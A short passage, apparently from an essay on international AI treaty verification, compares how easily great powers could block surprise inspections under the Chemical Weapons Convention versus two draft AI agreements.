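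The default also matters when the inspected country is a great power. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. The earlier AI draft would require a majority of a 15-member Council to vote in favour, and the later one would require the agreement of both the United States and China. The chemical treaty's inspections are much harder for a powerful country to block, but no government has demanded one in 29 years.
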